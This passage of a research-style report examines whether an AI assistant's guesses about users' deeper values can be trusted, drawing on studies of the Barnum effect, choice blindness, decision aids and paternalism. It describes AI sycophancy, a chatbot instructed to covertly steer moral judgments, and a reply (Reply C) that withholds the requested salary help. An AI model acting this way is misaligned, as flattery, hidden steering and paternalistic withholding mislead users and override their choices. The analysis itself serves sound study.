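When the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, U is 0.2. When they are 0.55 and 0.45, U is 0.9, so the system would ask about the second case. An assistant advising the user with the job offer could likewise ask about whatever it is least sure of. If the salary request is clear but the partner's view isn't, one question about the partner is more useful than five about pay.

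In the conversations, participants used 12 different features to decide what was respectful, and only two participants relied on the same set. One person considered only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. A model given only the fact that someone valued respect could have predicted little about what they would approve of.

The model's average accuracy was 68% with the reflective dialogue, compared with 59% for a version without it. The researchers adjusted these scores because one answer was much more common than the other. In the smaller study of a self-driving car, accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it, and the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points.

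It isn't clear how much of the gain came from reflection. In the 2024 account, the comparison model was given only what participants had written before the reflective step, so it also had less text to learn from. The 2025 paper by Blair and colleagues describes a comparison model that was also given the later examples, but reports the same results. The 2024 version names GPT-4 Turbo as the language model, while the 2025 version names GPT-3.5.

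Conversation wasn't always the best source of evidence either. For the self-driving car, a simple statistical model that learned from 30 of a person's own judgments reached 79%, and a similar model that pooled everyone's judgments reached 77%, compared with 65% for the dialogue. For respect, where participants disagreed more, the individual models reached 59% and the pooled model did no better than guessing. The dialogue used only four examples per person in that study. Dialogue therefore seems most useful when people differ and examples are scarce. This is the usual situation with a major life decision, such as whether to accept a job in another city, because people have few similar past decisions to learn from.

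Blair and colleagues also report that the system's suggestions led several people to revise what they meant by respect, and that seven of the 21 participants went back to explain the first sequences again. If the comparison model used only answers from before the suggestions, its score could be lower partly because the conversation had changed the judgments it was predicting.

Researchers could help separate these effects by asking participants to judge some of the scenes before the conversation. If the dialogue also helped a model predict those earlier judgments, it would have brought out something that already guided participants. If it helped only with later judgments, participants might have learned something from the conversation or adopted the system's suggestions, and accuracy scores alone couldn't show which.

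## Does a user's agreement show that the AI was right?

Suppose an assistant guesses at its users' deeper values, and 30% of its guesses are right, meaning that the user would endorse the value after a week's thought. Suppose also that users accept 90% of the right guesses and 70% of the wrong ones, because most of the wrong ones sound plausible too. Out of 1,000 guesses, users would accept 270 of the 300 right ones and 490 of the 700 wrong ones. Since only 270 of the 760 accepted guesses would be right, a user's agreement would raise the chance that a guess was right from 30% to about 36%.

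A user's rejection is more informative than agreement. Users reject 30 right guesses and 210 wrong ones, so a rejected guess has a 12.5% chance of being right.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds, meaning the number of right guesses for each wrong one. If a is the share of right guesses that users accept, and b is the share of wrong guesses that they accept, then

odds after a yes = odds before × a / b.

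In this example, users accept 90% of right guesses (a) and 70% of wrong ones (b), so a/b is about 1.3. Even if they accepted every right guess, a yes would mean only a 38% chance that the guess was right. If they still accepted 90% of right guesses but only 20% of wrong ones, the chance would be 66%. Agreement is informative only to the extent that users reject wrong guesses, and it provides no evidence if they accept right and wrong guesses equally often.

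Asking again doesn't solve this. Five independent yeses would raise the chance that the AI was right from 30% to 60%, but a user who agrees out of politeness will probably do so all five times.

A user's agreement doesn't settle whether the AI has identified a deeper value. If any agreement were enough, a horoscope would identify deeper values whenever a reader agreed with it. This applies even if the user is the authority on the question and not just a witness, as one could argue because Klingefjord and colleagues only require a value that the user would agree with.

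### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a similar test, in which a psychologist gave 39 of his own students a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and secret ambitions. A week later, he gave each student a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were all identical, and most of their 13 statements came from an astrology book he had found on a newsstand.

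On a scale from 0 to 5, 34 of the 39 students gave the sketch a 4 or a 5 for revealing the basic characteristics of their personality. On average, they marked about ten of the 13 statements as true. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, and 28 agreed that security was one of their major goals in life. If an assistant told the user with the job offer "underneath, you're looking for security", the user would probably agree, whether or not money worries had anything to do with the request.

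Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect. The students may have been right about themselves, since most people do criticise themselves. But Forer argued that a client's confirmation is useless as a test of the psychologist when the statement would fit anyone. He thought that people differ less in which traits they have than in how much each one matters compared with the others. The same is true of values. "Your relationship matters to you" fits nearly everyone who has a partner, so a user's agreement with it is no evidence for a claim that would distinguish them from other users, such as "it matters more to you than paying off the debt".

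The students also trusted the questionnaire more than their own answers justified. One accepted only five of the statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still rated the questionnaire 4 out of 5.

Later research suggests that people are less gullible. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, review dozens of studies and argue that people accept these statements largely because they fit and there is nothing to compare them with. People can often reject false feedback when it is specific. In one study, participants rated a general sketch as accurate, but when asked whether it described them as a unique person, they said no. An assistant could ask a similar question, such as "Is this about you, or would most people in your position say the same?"

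In another study in the review, participants compared a general sketch with real results from a personality test. They rated the general sketch as more accurate, though less individual. If users respond in the same way to guesses about their values, an assistant could get more agreement with vague guesses than with correct ones.

### Guesses people like to hear

Most of the studies that Dickson and Kelly review also found that people accept favourable descriptions of themselves more readily than unfavourable ones. Part of the reason may be that favourable statements are true of more people. But the preference matters here because descriptions of someone's deeper values are often flattering. "You care more about the people in your life than about money" is more pleasant to hear than "You care more about impressing your old classmates than about either", even though the second could be the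 better guess. A user's agreement with the first is therefore weaker evidence that the AI was right than agreement with the second would be.

*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that people judged an AI's fictitious predictions to be more valid, personalised, reliable and useful when its responses were positive. The paper links this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear, which can arise when developers train models on human ratings.

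The invented figures show how such training could go wrong. Suppose a developer rewards the assistant whenever users accept its guesses, and the assistant gets better at making wrong guesses attractive. If users now accept 90% of wrong guesses, the same share as for right ones, the developer would see overall acceptance rise from 76% to 90%, which looks like progress. But the chance that an accepted guess is right would fall from 36% back to 30%, so a user's agreement would no longer be evidence that the guess was right.

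An assistant can also please users by going along with whatever they ask for, as GPT-4o did with the longboarder who wanted to be fearless. A user's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that the assistant was right, whether it reframed the request or accepted it as stated.

### Defending an answer one never gave

Experiments on what psychologists call choice blindness suggest that asking users to explain their agreement is a weaker check than it looks. An assistant might ask because agreement alone may be weak evidence, and someone who can say why the relationship comes first has presumably thought about it.

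In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked people walking through a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half of the 160 participants rated general principles. The rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight terrorism. The researchers then asked them all to turn back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explain them.

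By then, a strip of paper had come off the page and stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing different wording underneath. Two of the three statements were now the opposite of the ones participants had rated. Someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

Participants caught 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, even counting those who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. 69% of participants missed at least one of the two reversals. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read what participants had said and agreed that 53% of them had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once. Even when the original answer was at the very end of the scale, nearly a third of the reversals went unnoticed, and people who described their moral opinions as strong were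 no better at noticing.

The experimenters offered no arguments for either side, so the participants came up with their own. A fluent explanation therefore doesn't show that someone held a view before being asked to explain it.

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) applied the method in an election, surveying Swedish voters on 12 issues that divided the left from the right. While each voter filled in the form, the experimenter secretly prepared a second set of answers that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the voter's own. The 113 voters in this group corrected only 22% of the altered answers that they discussed. When the experimenter added up the score, 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp.

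When participants were asked again how they would vote, 10% had switched sides and 19% had gone from a clear intention to being undecided. The paper's headline figure of 48% open to changing sides includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Voting intentions hardly changed in a control group whose answers were not altered.

People's larger commitments can be firmer than their answers on single issues. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the study before a presidential election in Argentina. In person, 56 people caught 40% of the altered answers, but nobody who had named a candidate changed their mind. In an online version, about 3,100 participants caught 45% of the altered answers and changed their voting intentions about as often as a control group did.

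The Argentine voters were less confident about altered answers than about real ones, even when they didn't notice the alteration, so they may have sensed the change without being aware of it. This isn't conclusive, because in the online version the altered answers were also near the middle of the scale, where people may feel less sure anyway. Still, when a user agrees hesitantly, it may be worth asking a follow-up question.

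*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) concludes from two experiments that these changes can last when people come to believe something false about their earlier opinion and invent reasons for it. *Depolarizing American voters* makes the more cautious claim that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to the rival candidate "at least momentarily". It attributes this to people inferring their views from their own survey answers.

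When an assistant says "I wonder whether the relationship matters more to you," the user can see that the guess is the assistant's, so this differs from the trick in the experiments. The experiments are closer to an assistant with a memory that says, "You told me last month that you'd never put a job before your partner." If that summary is wrong, the user may accept it as a record of what they said and start defending it.

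### Conversations that recommended nothing

An assistant might try to avoid all this by helping the user think without giving its own opinions. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether such a conversation changes people's values. One of their dilemmas is nearly the same as the job offer in the running example.

The 200 participants, all adults in the United States, wrote advice on three dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit. Two of these concerned an 18-year-old whose stepfather wants him to study law and a 23-year-old who is about to move out of a household that depends on him. After advising on each dilemma, participants answered a third of the Schwartz questionnaire about their own values.

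Only the second round involved AI. The researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to discuss the dilemma before writing. The other 50 read a fixed text, compiled from the same three models' outputs, that restated the considerations already in the post. All three assistants had the same instructions, which were to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action, advocate any value or settle the dilemma. The instructions named no values.

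To score the answers, Rahman and colleagues averaged the ratings of seven items about a person's own aims, such as achievement and independence, and subtracted the average of ten items about caring for others and about tradition and security. A score of zero means that someone gives both kinds of value equal weight. All four groups began slightly below zero, which means they gave slightly more weight to the social values.

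After the conversations, the three AI groups' scores had crossed to the personal side. Relative to the change in the group that read the fixed text, they rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini on a 1-to-6 questionnaire. Dividing these differences by the spread of scores among participants gives effect sizes (d) between 0.37 and 0.51. These are small to medium effects, similar to those in experiments designed to change people's values.

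Most of the shift came from participants giving higher ratings to achievement and power. Their ratings for concern for others hardly changed.

By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared. About a third of this narrowing happened because the group that had read the fixed text moved towards the personal side too, and the rest because the AI groups moved back.

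Participants liked all three assistants, but how much they liked or trusted them did not reliably predict which participants' values had shifted. Participants' advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with another participant's conversation with the same assistant about the same dilemma. But they couldn't easily have spotted the influence by looking for copied sentences, because the longest shared run averaged fewer than two significant words.

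The experiment has two important limits. Participants who talked to an assistant spent about four minutes longer on the second round than those who read the text, so extra time to think may explain some of the shift. Participants were also advising strangers. Rahman and colleagues suggest the influence might be stronger and longer-lasting when the dilemma is the user's own, and they cite research on sycophancy in personal conflicts as a reason for concern. The influence could also be weaker, because the user with the job offer knows far more about their own partner than any participant knew about the people on Reddit.

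Timing matters most when judging a user's agreement. If an assistant helps someone think through a job offer and then asks "So which matters more to you?", it is asking when its influence is probably greatest. In this experiment, the answer would have leaned towards the career, although one might expect a question about what matters most to draw the opposite, nobler answer. An assistant that recorded either answer as the user's deeper value might be recording the effect of its own conversation.

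### Chats with a hidden aim

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot try to shift people's moral judgements in a set direction. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of these conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to raise the rating if it was below 5 or lower it if it was above 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

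The chatbot's instructions resemble a description of a good adviser. It had to act as an empathetic dialogue coach with a neutral position, show that it understood the participant's reasons before adding a new perspective, and make its points through questions and comparisons. It was also told never to reveal which way it was steering the participant.

The chatbot shifted ratings in both directions. When it argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Participants found this chatbot as convincing as the one that talked about pets. Teng and colleagues infer from this that people were unaware of the influence, but the evidence is only indirect.

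The two-week result is less secure than the immediate one. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time. Participants' high ratings of acts they had never discussed also fell over the two weeks. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift by comparing the first rating with the second, and the second with the third, but they don't report a comparison of the first with the third, which would settle the matter.

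The immediate change also has a more charitable explanation. Someone who rates an act 8 may have overlooked an excuse, and someone who rates it 2 may have overlooked a victim. An honest discussion of both sides could bring both people closer to the middle. Because the experiment compared these chats with chats about pets, it can't show how much of the movement came from the chatbot's hidden aim and how much from five minutes of thinking about the act.

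The two experiments' findings about how long such effects last are compatible. Teng and colleagues asked people to judge the same acts again, and a person can remember an argument about a manager and his relative for two weeks. Rahman and colleagues looked for a change in general priorities after a new dilemma had replaced the old one.

### Learning or suggestion?

All advice influences people, even advice that nobody considers manipulative. A friend who asks how the user's partner feels about moving draws attention to the partner's feelings, and Reply A draws attention to money by helping only with the salary. As the "thinking partner" conversations showed, an assistant can't avoid this by staying neutral, so its influence on a user's answer is not an objection by itself.

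Some of the influence is learning. A user who hadn't realised that their partner would lose a work permit by moving should change their mind when told. The participants who shifted towards personal values may also have learned something, perhaps that they had been too ready to tell strangers to sacrifice themselves for their families. If that lesson was general, one would expect the shift to persist in the next dilemma, but it had mostly disappeared by then. The lesson might still have applied only to the dilemma they had discussed.

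A user has learned something if a relevant fact, argument or distinction changed their mind. They have followed a suggestion if an equally well-presented case for a different value would have persuaded them just as much. Users often can't tell which has happened, but some observations can help distinguish the two.

The most direct test is for researchers to suggest decoy values, which they have reason to think are wrong for the person. A reversed story would have tested the people who voted on discipline and curiosity in much the same way. Suggesting decoys would measure b in the opening calculation.

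What users volunteer is also useful, although the choice-blindness studies show that people often give reasons for choices they didn't make. Details are better evidence when the assistant couldn't have supplied them and somebody could check them. For example, "I turned down a transfer two years ago because of this" is better evidence than "I suppose people matter more than money," which anyone could have said. About half the Swedish voters who resisted the false score pointed to how they had voted before or to their political identity. Some may have just been stubborn, but the experimenter hadn't invented their voting records.

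A user's correction is often more informative than their agreement. Suppose the assistant suggests that the relationship comes first, and the user answers, "It's not that, it's that we always move for my job and never for theirs." The user has rejected the guess and supplied a more specific value that the assistant hadn't put into words. A user who was only being polite would be less likely to answer this way, though the assistant may still have set the topic.

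Another check is to tell the user where the suggestion came from. When Forer read out the first statement and asked who had something similar on their sheet, every hand went up and the class burst out laughing. They had trusted the sketch because they believed he had written it for them. A suggestion may also stop persuading a user who learns that the assistant says the same thing to everyone who mentions a partner, but the fact about the work permit would matter just as much as before.

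Waiting to see whether a user's change of mind lasts gives only limited evidence that the AI was right. A change that disappears by the next day was probably shallow, but people also forget things they had good reason to believe. A change that lasts may reflect learning, but Strandberg and colleagues also produced lasting changes with false feedback. Waiting is more useful with a record of the user's values from before the conversation. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring people's values before they talk to the assistant, by an independent method, or again after a delay.

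The user with the job offer could do a simple version of this by listing what matters to them about the move before opening the chat, then making a new list a few days later without looking at the first. If living with their partner is only on the second list, the user may have learned something or may have been talked into it.

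## What do medicine and counselling show about helping people clarify their values?

Doctors and counsellors have spent decades helping people work out what matters to them, and they have tested their methods in far more trials than anyone has run on AI conversations about values.

Patients most clearly need help clarifying their values when the medical evidence doesn't favour one treatment. *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (2026), an opinion piece by physicians in the Los Angeles Times, describes a retired teacher who arrived frightened because an AI symptom checker had favoured an invasive heart procedure. When they talked, the physicians learned that the teacher most wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication and monitoring suited those aims better. The title overstates the point, since any chatbot can ask what matters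 most to a patient, but it is harder to know whether asking leads to better decisions.

### Decision aids

A patient decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website that sets out a medical decision, gives the evidence on each option, and helps patients work out which features of the options matter most to them. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, list the exercises that an aid can use for this last step. Patients might:

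- divide a budget of points among the features of a treatment
- rank the features, or rate the pros and cons
- say how many years of life they would give up to avoid living in a certain state of health
- watch several characters make the decision and pick the one they identify with
- talk it over with someone.

This research uses "values" broadly to mean anything that matters to a person in a health decision. Wanting a short recovery counts, although it may only be a means to something else, such as seeing one's grandchildren. Many of the exercises therefore don't identify deeper values in this report's sense.

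*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey and colleagues, 2024) is the latest review of decision aids by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. It covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Across 21 of these trials, people who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely as people who received usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values. The reviewers consider this estimate moderately certain.

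Researchers are more certain that decision aids make people feel clearer. They use a 100-point scale of "decisional conflict" to measure how torn, uninformed or unsure people feel. On the part about personal values, people who used an aid scored about 8 points better.

However, they regretted their decisions about as much as everyone else. If the aids had led many people to choices they would endorse on reflection, we might expect less regret. But regret can also come from bad luck, and it may take time to appear. Witteman and colleagues mention a trial in which a values exercise reduced regret, but only after a year. Jordan (2024), summarising the Cochrane review, points out that no trial measured whether patients got the health outcomes they cared about.

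An aid provides facts as well as an exercise, and the facts alone might explain the better choices. Witteman and colleagues included only randomised trials that tested the exercise separately, and found 33 articles on 43 methods. The exercises reduced the share of people whose choices conflicted with their stated values by 4 percentage points. They also reduced decisional conflict by 0.2 standard deviations, which would leave the average person who did an exercise feeling less torn than about 58% of those who didn't. These benefits are small, and much of the evidence comes from people making hypothetical decisions.

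Multicriteria decision analysis did best at producing matches. In this method, people say how much each feature matters to them and a program calculates which option fits. Conversation, the method closest to what an assistant does, had weaker results. In one of its five trials, with 99 people who had advanced cancer, discussing end-of-life care improved communication but increased distress, and it didn't reduce decisional conflict. In another, with 894 women who had heavy periods, information alone made no difference to what they chose, but adding a conversation made them less likely to have a more invasive treatment. This shows that a conversation about values can change a major decision, but not that the change was an improvement.

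### Scoring a match

Researchers score whether a choice matches a person's values by working out which option the person's stated values favour and checking whether they chose it. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) asked 282 people with a history of other cancers to imagine having an early lung cancer that surgery and radiotherapy would treat about equally well. One group ranked six features of treatment. Another compared 12 pairs of unnamed treatments, and software estimated from their answers which features they cared about most. The third group stated a preference without doing either exercise, then ranked the features so that the researchers could score them too.

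The researchers predicted which treatment each person would prefer from the feature that person ranked first. If that was survival, they used the second feature, because survival didn't distinguish the treatments. People who compared pairs were more likely to prefer the predicted treatment than people who did no exercise, but they didn't feel any clearer about their values.

A score like this can mislead. Someone might rank mild side effects first but choose the harsher treatment because their second and third concerns both favour it, and the researchers would count that reasonable choice as a mismatch. The researchers also devised the score after collecting the data. They used rankings to identify the top feature in two groups but software in the other, and some of the apparent benefit may come from this difference.

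Witteman and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how to measure what matters to people, and even about whether it can be measured. They suspect that multicriteria decision analysis does well partly because the program shows people which option fits their answers, and researchers then test whether people chose an option that fits.

The choice of exercise can also affect which values people state. In a trial with men considering prostate cancer screening, one exercise made them slightly less likely to name the chance of dying as the most important feature, while another made them give it more importance. Neither exercise changed whether they intended to be screened. This resembles the reversals Slovic found with bets, and it means the same choice could match a man's values after one exercise and conflict with them after the other.

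The score only measures how well choices match stated values. Reply A would do very well on it, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that an exercise had found a deeper value.

### Motivational interviewing

Decision aids are meant for choices where the best option differs from person to person, but counsellors who use motivational interviewing usually have a particular change in mind, such as drinking less. The psychologist William Miller developed the method in the 1980s for people with alcohol problems, and later expanded it with Stephen Rollnick. The counsellor asks open questions, reflects back the answers, and draws out the client's own reasons for changing, because arguing for the change tends to make people defend what they already do. For example, a client might rate the importance of cutting down as 6 out of 10. The counsellor asks why it isn't a 3, and the client replies with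 reasons to cut down.

In 2010 Brad Lundahl and colleagues combined the results of 119 studies of motivational interviewing. It had a small effect of 0.28 standard deviations compared with weak alternatives, such as a waiting list or a leaflet. Its advantage over other specific treatments was 0.09, which could easily be due to chance. The benefit also varies by problem. *Estimating the Effect of Motivational Interventions in Patients with Eating Disorders* found pooled effects near zero on motivation, symptoms and weight compared with control treatments. Frost, Campbell and colleagues (2018) say in *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change* that the method is widely used but that it is unclear who benefits most.

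These studies measure whether people change their behaviour, so they can't show whether clients have discovered what they value. Whether the counsellor steers clients is also disputed. The client gives all the reasons, but the counsellor chooses which ones to ask for. Asking "Why a 6 and not a 9?" would have drawn out reasons to carry on drinking.

Miller's own work supports the view that this is steering. In 2015 he and Gary Rose compared the method with a "decisional balance", in which the counsellor gives equal attention to the arguments for and against change. They concluded that a decisional balance suits counsellors who want to stay neutral, but tends to weaken undecided clients' commitment to change. Defenders can reply that the client remains free to refuse, and that someone who seeks help with drinking has usually already chosen the direction.

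That reply doesn't work for the job offer, because the user has asked for help with pay and hasn't agreed to be talked out of moving. If an assistant asks "What would you miss most if you left?" but never asks what they would miss by staying, the user will give sincere reasons to stay. They may not notice any pressure, because the assistant has made no claim. Teng and colleagues' chatbot with a hidden aim also made its points through questions. For a user who hasn't decided, the decisional balance is the better model.

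### How well relatives know a patient's wishes

When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. Relatives have years of evidence about the person, so their accuracy gives some idea of how much an assistant could infer from a few messages.

In a typical test, patients say whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imagined situations, and a relative separately predicts their answers. In 2006, Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives. More than 90% of the situations involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*. Relatives were right 68% of the time, as *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports. Their accuracy was 79% when the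 question concerned the patient's current health and 58% when it concerned dementia.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review of studies of patients losing their mental abilities, reports similar results, with a median accuracy of 71% and individual results ranging from 33% to 100%.

Some of the high accuracy figures mean very little. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs of patients and relatives on imagined strokes. Relatives were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug, mainly because almost everyone wanted it. Only five patients didn't, and relatives identified just one of them. Gemini's guesses about how much people valued independent thinking had the same weakness.

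Shalowitz and colleagues found that one-off informal talks with the patient didn't help relatives predict the patient's wishes, and *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites later evidence that planning for future care doesn't reliably help either. A more structured conversation might help. In a study of 60 women over 70, relatives predicted better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. However, Witteman and colleagues point out that the result depended on which measure of agreement the researchers used.

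Ignorance may not explain all of the relatives' errors. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of relatives focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. An assistant that gives Reply C may likewise be putting the user's well-being ahead of the user's preferences.

### Predicting a patient's wishes with a language model

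Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed replacing some of this guesswork with a predictor based on surveys. It would use the wishes of people of similar age, sex and background to estimate what a patient wanted. Critics objected that this treats patients as members of a group. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) with a more personal version, the P4. It would further train a language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, health records, questionnaires and interviews.

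Georg Starke and Ralf Jox object in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024) that respecting a patient's autonomy requires us to understand the reasons for their preferences, not just predict them correctly. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that it helps to know whether a patient would want treatment even if nobody knows why. They add that a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) could point to evidence, such as an old email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in the state a friend's father was in after a stroke.

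*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) raises another objection to that example, a dilemma about whether relevant evidence about the individual exists. If the email exists, the family can read it themselves. If nothing like it exists, training on the patient's posts about football may only make the prediction look personal. The dilemma isn't decisive, because a program could find an email that no relative would have time to look for. But that would be a reason to build a good search tool, and the family could still make the judgment.

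Earp and colleagues also accept that nobody can fully check a P4's predictions, because the patient may die or never recover, and one who does recover may have changed. They suggest testing it on healthy people's choices in imagined situations, which is how researchers test relatives' predictions. Their prototype is unfinished and untested.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by a team that included Starke and Jox, comes closest to a test with real people. The team used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Their models were correct up to 70.6% of the time and were more accurate than the participants' own partners. Even the version that used only demographic facts beat the partners, so the result doesn't show that the models captured much about each participant. None of the models was a language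 model trained on a person's own writing.

A second group, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, has tested a language model, but on artificial patients. For *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, they generated 50 patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. GPT-4 predicted about 70% of these patients' choices between treatments after seeing 28 earlier choices, but only 53% after seeing five, which is barely better than guessing. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), it predicted 80% of choices about kidney transplants after seeing five. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better. The bigger limitation is that a statistical formula produced the kidney patients' choices, whereas a real patient might care about something that isn't among the formula's features.

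More personal data doesn't always help. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports on a Columbia University study in which language models imitated about 1,800 people on new, non-medical questions. Models given more than 500 of a person's answers scored 0.748, while models given 14 demographic facts scored 0.746.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* found that 21 of 26 experienced surrogates, people who had made decisions for patients, supported the idea of tools that predict patients' preferences, but they wanted to decide how to use the predictions. A general assistant has much less need to predict preferences, because its user can usually answer a question.

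### From the clinic to a general assistant

The job offer resembles the decisions that these aids are for, since no expert can say which choice is best for every couple. An assistant could borrow the aids' exercises, for example by asking the user to divide 100 points between pay, security, living together and anything else they want to add. Letting users add their own items matters because Witteman and colleagues warn that ready-made lists may leave no room for a patient's own concerns, and a standard list wouldn't include a concern like "We always move for my job".

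However, a patient who opens a decision aid expects questions about what matters to them, while the user asked how to negotiate a salary. The assistant can help with the negotiation and offer the exercise as optional. Developers of medical aids also know the options in advance and can gather evidence on each. The user's options are less certain. They might negotiate remote work, delay the start, or go alone for a year. An exercise that compares only "take it" with "turn it down" could lead the user to give up something they could have kept.

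The human setting is harder to reproduce. Decision aids are supposed to supplement a consultation, as NZ Doctor notes, so a clinician who knows the case and is responsible for the patient's care can notice a misunderstanding. Motivational interviewers are trained, and supervisors can listen to recordings to check whether the interviewers are steering clients. A developer could review an AI assistant's conversations in a similar way, but nobody would be responsible for the user's case.

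Asking also achieves little if the answer doesn't affect the advice. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) gave language models two medical cases with statements of what the patient valued. The models acknowledged the values every time, but their advice moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of how aggressive the recommended treatment was. A small change can be right when the medical facts strongly favour one treatment. But a user who hears their values repeated back may assume the assistant has taken them into account, even if the advice barely changed.

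Researchers can contact trial participants months later to ask whether they regret their choice. An AI assistant may never learn what the user chose, so it can't find out whether its questions helped unless someone follows up.

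## When is a reframing paternalistic, and when is it presumptuous?

Someone who gets unwelcome advice might reply "I can decide that for myself." This is a complaint about *paternalism*, which means influencing a person for their own good in a way that replaces their judgment with one's own. They might also reply "You don't know me," which is a complaint about *presumption*, or claiming to know what another person cares about without enough evidence or without the standing to say so.

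An adviser can be paternalistic without being presumptuous, and vice versa. A woman who hides a bad test result from her husband of forty years may know exactly what he cares about, but she is still being paternalistic. A stranger on a train who tells you that you are obviously lonely, then goes back to his newspaper, is being presumptuous, but he isn't trying to control what you do.

### Interfering for someone's own good

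The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a widely used definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or failing to do it, when:

- this interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy
- the other person hasn't consented to it
- the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare or promote their interests, values or good.

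The user with the job offer didn't consent to Reply C's advice about the relationship, and the only apparent reason for giving it is the user's own good. It is less clear whether Reply C interferes with the user's autonomy. Dworkin counts withholding information as interference if the person has a right to it. Reply C cuts back the salary advice, but it isn't obvious that anyone has a right to salary advice from a chatbot. Dworkin accepts that people may have to settle a moral question like this before applying the definition.

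People who think paternalism is sometimes justified disagree about when. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist must let him go, while a hard paternalist might not. Joel Feinberg, who developed this distinction, defended the soft form.

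An assistant can nearly always give a warning, so it rarely needs to stop anyone. Reply B is like asking the man whether he has heard about the bridge, without stopping him.

Dworkin also separates weak paternalism, which corrects how people pursue their own ends, from strong paternalism, which corrects the ends themselves. Making someone wear a seatbelt is weak paternalism if they care more about safety than convenience, and strong paternalism if they would rather feel the wind in their hair. Talk of deeper values blurs this distinction. An assistant that says "What you really care about is the relationship" seems to be helping with an end the user already has. If the guess is wrong, it has replaced the user's end with another, and a persuaded user may never notice.

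### A low view of someone's judgment

In 2000 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued that paternalism needn't restrict anyone's liberty, or even aim at their good. In her account, people act paternalistically when they take over a matter that is properly someone else's because they think their own judgment is better. In one of her examples, someone refuses to help a friend build shelves because they think the friend relies too much on others. The refusal is paternalistic even if the friend has no right to the help. Reply C is similar, because it holds back some of the salary advice on the ground that something else would be better for the user. Shiffrin's account can therefore be applied to it without settling whether the user had a right to the advice.

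Under Jonathan Quong's 2011 account, an act is paternalistic only if it attempts to benefit someone and is motivated by a negative judgment about their ability to manage the decision well if they had the relevant information. This exempts much ordinary advice. Telling the user once that rent in the new city would take half the raise implies only that they may not know, while telling them four times implies that they can't weigh it properly.

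Both accounts depend on motives, and it is unclear whether a language model ever has a low opinion of a user. One can instead ask whether someone who trusted the user to decide might give the same reply. Such a person might give Reply B, because one can trust people's judgment and still point out something they overlooked. Reply C's steering is hard to explain unless whoever gave it expected the user to choose badly otherwise.

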